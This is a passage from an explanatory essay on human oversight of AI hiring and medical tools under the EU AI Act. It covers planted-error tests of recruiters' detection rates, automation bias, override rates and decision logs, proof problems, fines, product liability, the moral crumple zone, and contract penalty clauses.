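| Wrong marks rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 36% to 81% | 53% to 67% |
| Right marks rejected | 8 of 380 (2.1%) | 80 of 3,800 (2.1%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.9% to 4.1% | 1.7% to 2.6% |

Overrides improve this tool's accuracy only if h is more than 19 times f. The measured ratio was about 28 in both tests. In the small test, however, the true values could be as bad as 36% for h and 4.1% for f, a ratio of about nine, so the recruiters might be making the tool's results worse. In the large test, even the least favourable ends of the two intervals give a ratio of about 20, which is still above the required 19.

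The large test covers 4,000 applications. At three minutes each, that is 200 hours of work, which 20 recruiters could share by checking 200 applications each. Sharing the work makes the result less precise, because two decisions by the same recruiter tend to be more alike than two by different recruiters. If the correlation is 0.1, the 200 errors carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the interval for h widens to roughly 51% to 69%. Each recruiter would also see only ten errors, too few to assess any of them individually with much precision.

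If a provider made half of the marks wrong, it would need only 400 applications to get 200 errors, which would save nine tenths of the time. But with errors that common, the detection rate would probably come out too high.

To test for automation bias in particular, the provider needs a second group who judge the same applications without seeing the tool's marks. If the second group judges 75% of the wrongly marked applicants correctly and the first group rejects only 60% of the wrong marks, the marks have apparently lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. If the second group also gets 60% right, the recruiters simply find these applicants hard to judge.

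The provider should repeat the test after updates. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, and many updates that change where the tool fails will not trigger one. The repeat test needs at least as many planted errors as the original. If the detection rate falls from 60% to 50%, tests with 200 planted errors per round would show a drop of 10 points, plus or minus 9.7, which is barely distinguishable from chance. With 20 errors per round, the margin is 31 points, so the provider could miss a drop of half in the recruiters' detection rate.

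### What a low override rate leaves open

An employer that doesn't run a test can still count how often its recruiters override the tool. Suppose two employers each find ten overrides in 1,000 marks.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's accuracy | 99% | 90% |
| Wrong marks | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong marks overridden | 9 | 10 |
| Right marks overridden | 1 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
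| Errors left at the end | 2 | 90 |

A low override rate can result from an excellent tool and an alert recruiter, or from a mediocre tool and a recruiter who approves nearly everything. The rate is (1 − p)h + pf, where p is the tool's accuracy, h is the share of its wrong recommendations that the recruiter overrides, and f is the share of its correct recommendations that the recruiter overrides. Many combinations of the three give the same result. A high rate is also ambiguous, since either a bad tool or a stubborn recruiter can produce it.

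Logs help if they record the tool's output, the recruiter's decision and when she made it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers must each keep the logs for at least six months (Bauer 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). But Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each match. For a hiring tool, the provider decides whether to record decision times.

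Decision times can show that a review never happened. If the recruiter approves 200 marks at nine seconds each, she has not read 200 CVs. A long time proves less, because she may have left the file open while she was on the phone. A short time can also be justified, for example when the post requires a driving licence and the applicant has none.

Re-reviewing a random sample comes closest to answering the question. A second recruiter reviews 100 files on which the first accepted the tool's mark, without seeing that mark or the first recruiter's decision. About nine of the 100 marks would be wrong at Employer B, while at Employer A there is a 90% chance that none would be. Even if the second recruiter finds no errors, the true share could still be as high as 3%, and she makes mistakes of her own. But 100 files at three minutes each take five hours, which even a small employer can manage once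 or twice a year.

### Proving bias from one decision

When a recruiter wrongly agrees with a tool that an applicant is unsuitable, the applicant has only that one decision to complain about. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a single decision will rarely be enough to show that automation bias influenced the outcome, because psychologists establish a bias from many data points, usually in experiments.

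Suppose recruiters who work without the tool reject 40 of every 100 applicants like her, and recruiters who see a low score reject 60. If a low score never helps anyone, it caused 20 of those 60 rejections, but nobody can tell which 20. For any one of the 60 rejected applicants, the chance that the score made the difference is one in three. A court that asks whether the score more likely than not caused the rejection would therefore dismiss all 60 claims.

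Laux and Ruschemeier note that re-enacting the process as an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much. A standardised test of the recruiter might be cheaper, but none exists yet. The nearest model is the Implicit Association Test for unconscious social bias, but psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour. It also measures associations between ideas, while automation bias mainly involves attention.

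So they expect the proof to come mainly from expert testimony. A psychologist would review the conditions under which the recruiter worked, such as what anyone had told her about the bias, and look for signs of inattention in the time stamps. This depends on the provider and the employer having kept good records. If a case reached the Court of Justice of the EU, the experts' credentials would matter a great deal because the Court does little fact-finding of its own. Where the science is uncertain, it has looked at experts' fields and whether they work for public or private institutions.

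Such testimony can show that the arrangement made bias more likely, but not that bias decided this applicant's case. That may be enough for an authority, which has to prove only that the provider or the employer failed to make effective oversight possible. An applicant seeking compensation normally also has to prove what caused her loss.

When the suspected error is unfairness, experts may disagree about whether an overseer who let the result stand missed an error at all, let alone why. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that promises to select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful one. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool picks four men and three women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the promised threshold. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and with so few people the gap is weak evidence of unfairness. The overseer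 is also not bound by the provider's threshold. She has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics.

### Fines and enforcement so far

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, authorities can fine providers that breach their duties under Article 16, and deployers that breach theirs under Article 26, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers' duties include complying with Article 14, because Article 16(a) obliges them to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. For a software company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. The rule does not list the overseer among those whom authorities can fine.

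These are maximum fines, and they are well below the Act's highest. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives a limit of €35 million or 7% of turnover for the banned practices it covers. Member states set the detailed rules on penalties, which may also include warnings and non-monetary measures, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. In some countries, courts will impose the fines.

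Nobody has been fined for poor human oversight under the Act, because the duties do not apply yet. Enforcement has begun on other matters. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 29 August 2026. The requests concerned model safety and security, copyright, and summaries of training data. National authorities, not the AI Office, will enforce the oversight rules for most high-risk systems. *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces a paragraph that requires them to report their fines to the Commission every year, so the reports should eventually show whether any authority is enforcing Article 14(4)(b).

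### Who pays for the harm

Fines go to the state, so someone who has been harmed needs a separate claim for compensation. Whether that claim succeeds depends mostly on the kind of harm.

A patient who is physically injured would most obviously claim against the provider. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Bauer lists two features that help in AI cases: a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory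 safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies to an insulin pump, a patient could arguably rely on this last presumption by showing that nobody was able to override the pump in time.

Under the directive, if a defective pump delivers an overdose and a nurse overlooks the alarm, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, although it may be able to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. But if the patient oversees the pump herself and is at fault, a court may reduce her compensation.

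None of this helps the woman ranked 60th, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. Her best claim is against the employer. Under EU equal-treatment law, if she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But if the tool misread her CV only because of her unusual wording, she may have no claim against anyone unless she can link that wording to something the law protects, such as her ethnic origin.

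The AI Liability Directive, proposed by the Commission in 2022, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. If a provider had breached certain duties, explicitly including the duty to design for effective human oversight, a court could have presumed a link between the breach and the output that did the harm. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer sees no successor.

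The applicant has lost less than it seems, because a recital of the proposal excluded cases in which the AI only advised a person who then made the decision, on the ground that the harm could be traced to a human act. A recruiter who follows a ranking fits that description. The drafters assumed that a person who receives advice still decides for herself, but Article 14(4)(b) calls that assumption into question.

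### The moral crumple zone

The recruiter has no duties under the AI Act, and her employer will usually be liable to outsiders for her mistakes, but she can still lose her job. A doctor who oversees a diagnostic system can face a negligence claim, and prosecutors can charge individuals regardless of what the Act provides.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to a complex automated system can take the moral and legal blame for a failure she had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. Operators thought it was closed because of a light in the control room, but the light indicated only that the valve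 had received the signal to close.

Whether blame is misplaced depends on what the person could have done. If letters go out ten minutes after the ranking, no recruiter could have stopped them, and blaming the recruiter is wrong. The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe is a harder case because she could have watched the road, but prosecutors charged only her and not the company that had made inattention likely. One can hold her partly responsible and still think that more of the blame belonged to the company.

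Designating an overseer could make this worse. Suppose the log shows that she took nine seconds to approve the output that caused the harm. It probably doesn't show that her manager gave her half an hour for 200 applications, because nobody logs that. Records meant to prove that oversight works then document her failure but not her employer's. Employers could correct this by recording, with each decision, how many files the overseer was assigned and how much time she had. They have little incentive to do so, which is a reason for authorities to ask for these records.

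### Can a contract penalty guarantee good oversight?

The AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn and the high-risk rules postponed, so Bauer argues that until late 2027 contracts, if anything, will determine whether human oversight is real. His September 2026 preprint concerns penalty clauses between companies, not fines under Article 99. A buyer cannot tell from a system's output whether competent people oversee it, and those people lose skill when the system works well. The provider therefore promises to pay a fixed sum if the work fails. Bauer argues that only a provider with real human capability can afford to promise enough.

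The compensation a provider must promise depends on how often the buyer can prove a failure. Suppose a failure costs her €100,000 and she could prove it in 85% of cases. If she checks the work with software built on the same underlying model as the provider's, both may make the same mistakes, which in Bauer's model could lower her chance of proving the failure to 51%. The provider must then promise €100,000 divided by 0.51, or about €196,000, to cover her loss on average.

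Courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay nearly twice the loss. Under the English test, set by the Supreme Court in 2015, a clause is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer assumes that courts could accept maintaining human capability as such an interest, but only where these clauses are worth enough to sustain it. This makes expectations self-fulfilling. In his calibration for England, companies come to expect a clause to be worth either one or four times the loss, with a tipping point at 1.77. If insurers withdraw cover for so long that providers can no longer pay 1.77 times the loss, expectations fall to one times the loss and stay there even after insurers return.

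Bauer acknowledges that no decided case supports the central assumption. He calibrated the numbers from legal sources and his own earlier work instead of estimating them from data. Software has verified part of the mathematics, but that cannot show that courts behave as they do in the model. Companies could also avoid the problem by writing the payment as a price adjustment, because the English test does not apply to those. Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy.

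His claim that a provider can certify its oversight only through such a promise seems too strong. A test with 200 planted errors directly measures whether people catch the system's mistakes, and the buyer can read the result before she signs. The promise does have an advantage over the test, because it still costs the provider money if the people who passed in March have stopped paying attention by November.
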